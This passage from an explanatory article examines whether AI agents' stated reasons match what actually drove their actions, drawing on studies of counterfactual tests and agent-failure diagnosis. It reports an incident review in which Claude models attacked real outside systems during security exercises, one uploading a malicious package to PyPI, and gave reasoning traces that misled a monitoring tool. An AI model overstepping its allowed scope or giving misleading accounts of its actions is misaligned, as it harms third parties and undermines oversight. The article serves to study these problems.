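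The sample of real influences was very small, because the figure shifted the typical answer in only eight of the 60 combinations of question and model. In seven of those eight, the typical answer was the misleading figure. The model had apparently accepted it as fact, which anyone reading the prompt and the answer could have noticed. The scoring rule also became stricter when the question did. When the researchers rescored 60 of the "actually changed" replies under the original rule, between 42% and 79% named the figure, depending on the group, and the models no longer named it more often when it had influenced them. The wording of the question therefore mattered a great deal, but the drop from 100% to 9% exaggerates its effect.

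The experiment suggests that a reason isn't more accurate simply because the model wrote it first. It doesn't test whether an early note keeps later news of a complaint from distorting the agent's account, since nobody told these models whether their estimates were right, and "before" and "after" were only a few lines apart. The refund agent's manager has a better chance of hearing about a real influence if she asks "What changed your decision?" instead of "What could have influenced you?", which will get her a list of everything suspicious in the case.

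### Explaining first or answering first

Experiments with pictures found that order did matter, but in favour of explanations written afterwards. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested eight open models that answer questions about photographs. The researchers used image-editing software to remove one object, such as a backpack, and measured how far the model's answer probabilities moved:

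shift = ½ × (sum of the absolute changes in the probability of each answer)

If the probabilities of three answers go from 70, 20 and 10 per cent to 40, 50 and 10, the shift is ½ × (30 + 30 + 0) = 30 points. The researchers then checked whether the model's explanations mentioned the object. If explanations reflect what influenced the answer, the model should mention an object more often when removing it causes a large shift.

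The table gives the average correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentioned the object.

| Task | Explanation first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about photographs | .200 | .303 |
| Whether a photograph supports a statement | .129 | .264 |

Answering first gave better results for all eight models on both tasks. The advantage remained among cases in which both orders led to the same answer. It was less consistent in a smaller test that changed an object's colour instead of removing the object, appearing in 11 of 16 comparisons.

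These correlations are low in either order, so the explanations often left out an object that mattered or mentioned one that didn't. The comparison may also be biased against explaining first. When the researchers ran pictures through the editing software without removing anything, one model's answers shifted by 0.079 on average if it explained first and 0.035 if it answered first. The written reasoning apparently adds variation, which would weaken the correlation even if the explanations were equally good.

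In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested a different change in order. They had models label a text, quote the evidence for the label and explain it. Asking for the explanation before the evidence made little difference, though the label came first both times. The language of the explanation mattered more. When the researchers masked the words that Qwen2.5-7B had quoted from Hindi texts, its label changed in 72% of cases if it had explained itself in Hindi, but in only 46% if it had done so in English. A shop that receives complaints in Hindi and wants explanations in English could therefore get less accurate ones, whether the agent writes them before or after it acts.

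These results don't make a strong case for preferring accounts written before the act or after it. In the picture experiments, the model had just given its answer and still had the picture in its input. A manager who asks about a refund a week later can't assume that her agent still has all the information it had when it acted.

### Removing the suspected cause

If the agent gives the photograph as its reason both before and after the refund, the manager can rerun the case without the photograph, just as she could rerun it without the note of praise. If the agent pays about as often as before, the photograph probably wasn't the reason. If it pays much less often, the photograph mattered, though something else may have mattered too.

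She needs to restart the agent from a point before it read whatever she is removing, and also remove any plan or reason it wrote afterward. If she deletes the note of praise but leaves a line in which the agent wrote "this customer deserves a generous response", the note can still affect the payment through that line.

She first has to narrow down the many places where she could intervene in a long session. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes 170 failed runs in which people marked the critical step, meaning the earliest error from which the agent never recovered. Three people who independently labelled 30 of the runs agreed closely (an average kappa of 0.89). The paper also presents a program that derives rules from the tools and policies, checks every step against them, and has a language model choose the critical step. The program could flag a refund that the agent paid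 before opening the order. But it doesn't rerun the agent, so it can locate the mistake but can't test what led to it.

In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) run the agent again, keeping the suspected cause but changing the rest of the task. Suppose an agent analyses a spreadsheet and stops without saving the report it was asked for. A language model generates the hypothesis that the agent tends to stop once it has finished the calculation. The researchers' software then builds new tasks, such as a database query, that also require a calculation followed by a saved file. They count the mistake as a recurring behaviour if the agent repeats it in at least two-thirds of the new tasks, with a minimum of three tasks.

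They tested 119 proposed explanations in this way:

| Result in the new tasks | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The error never recurred | 48 (40%) |
| It recurred in fewer than two-thirds | 26 (22%) |
| It recurred in at least two-thirds | 20 (17%) |
| Fewer than three tasks tested | 25 (21%) |

Explanations that sound general often fail this test. The figures probably overstate how well the explanations do, because an error counted as recurring in a task if it happened in any one of several attempts. On the other hand, even if an error never recurs, the proposed cause may have contributed to it in the original task, together with something else that was needed to trigger it.

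Recurrence doesn't prove the cause either. An agent that forgets to save files in every new task may do so even when there is no calculation to finish. To rule this out, Huang and colleagues would also need tasks without the calculation. For the refund agent, varying the products while keeping the note of praise would show whether lenient refunds are a wider problem, but finding out whether the note is responsible would require removing it.

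### How Anthropic revised its explanation

Anthropic used several of these methods to investigate its own models after real harm. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises. The models had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

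In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning trace that the internet it had reached was simulated. In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic concluded from such statements that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

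The later assessment drew on four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it showed about Mythos 5 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | It usually called the internet simulated, or explained away signs that it was real | Models don't write down everything that affects them |
| Follow-up questions to copies of the session | It admitted possible real harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when told that the answer was private | Answers varied with the wording |
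| Tools that translate activations into words | In 44 of 234 actions where the trace called the environment simulated, they gave signs that it was real | The tools can confabulate |
| Reruns of edited copies | Signs that the internet was real changed what it wrote more than what it did | Earlier harmful steps remained in the context |

The reruns tested the model's stated reason most directly. If Mythos 5 acted because it thought the internet was simulated, it should have held back when that became doubtful. Investigators added evidence that the system was real, such as genuine security certificates, just before the model committed to the upload. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without the added evidence.

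When the investigators added a line stating plainly that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route. So its belief about where it was mattered, but the possibility of a simulation seems to have been enough for it to continue. According to the July explanation, by contrast, the model had made an honest mistake about where it was.

The investigators also showed other copies of Mythos 5 the output of each action separately, and the copies judged 79% of these outputs to come from real systems. In the original session, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. It could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but something in the long session, perhaps partly its previous activity, kept it from doing so. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before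 the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

Reruns partly supported the reasons two other models gave. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked significantly less often. An unreleased research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. It stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from that point, and never when the investigators made the company look fictional. The name seems to have contributed to its decision to stop, but a reader of the original session would have greatly overestimated how reliably the name made it stop.

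Anthropic says it trusts reasoning traces and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It also acknowledges that both depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting this honestly. Those two points were in doubt for Mythos 5, and the case against its explanation rests largely on reruns and on showing the same evidence to separate copies of the model. The reruns also have weaknesses, since other language models graded most of the results and sometimes simulated the replies of outside systems.

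The follow-up answers also changed when the harness summarised the session to save space. Mythos 5 almost never acknowledged that it might be affecting real systems just before the second summary, but did so in about 40% of answers just after it. Its past actions were the same, but it was now working from a different text.

In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covered separate tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. An explanation of one of those nine runs should also account for why the other 34 went differently, and some of that difference may be chance.

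Mythos 5 wrote its reasoning before each action, but the trace was still misleading. When Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads reasoning traces, the software missed this incident because it concluded from the trace that nothing real was at stake. A note about a crushed parcel could mislead the refund agent's manager in the same way. She would do better to check the log against the shop's rules before she reads the agent's reasons.
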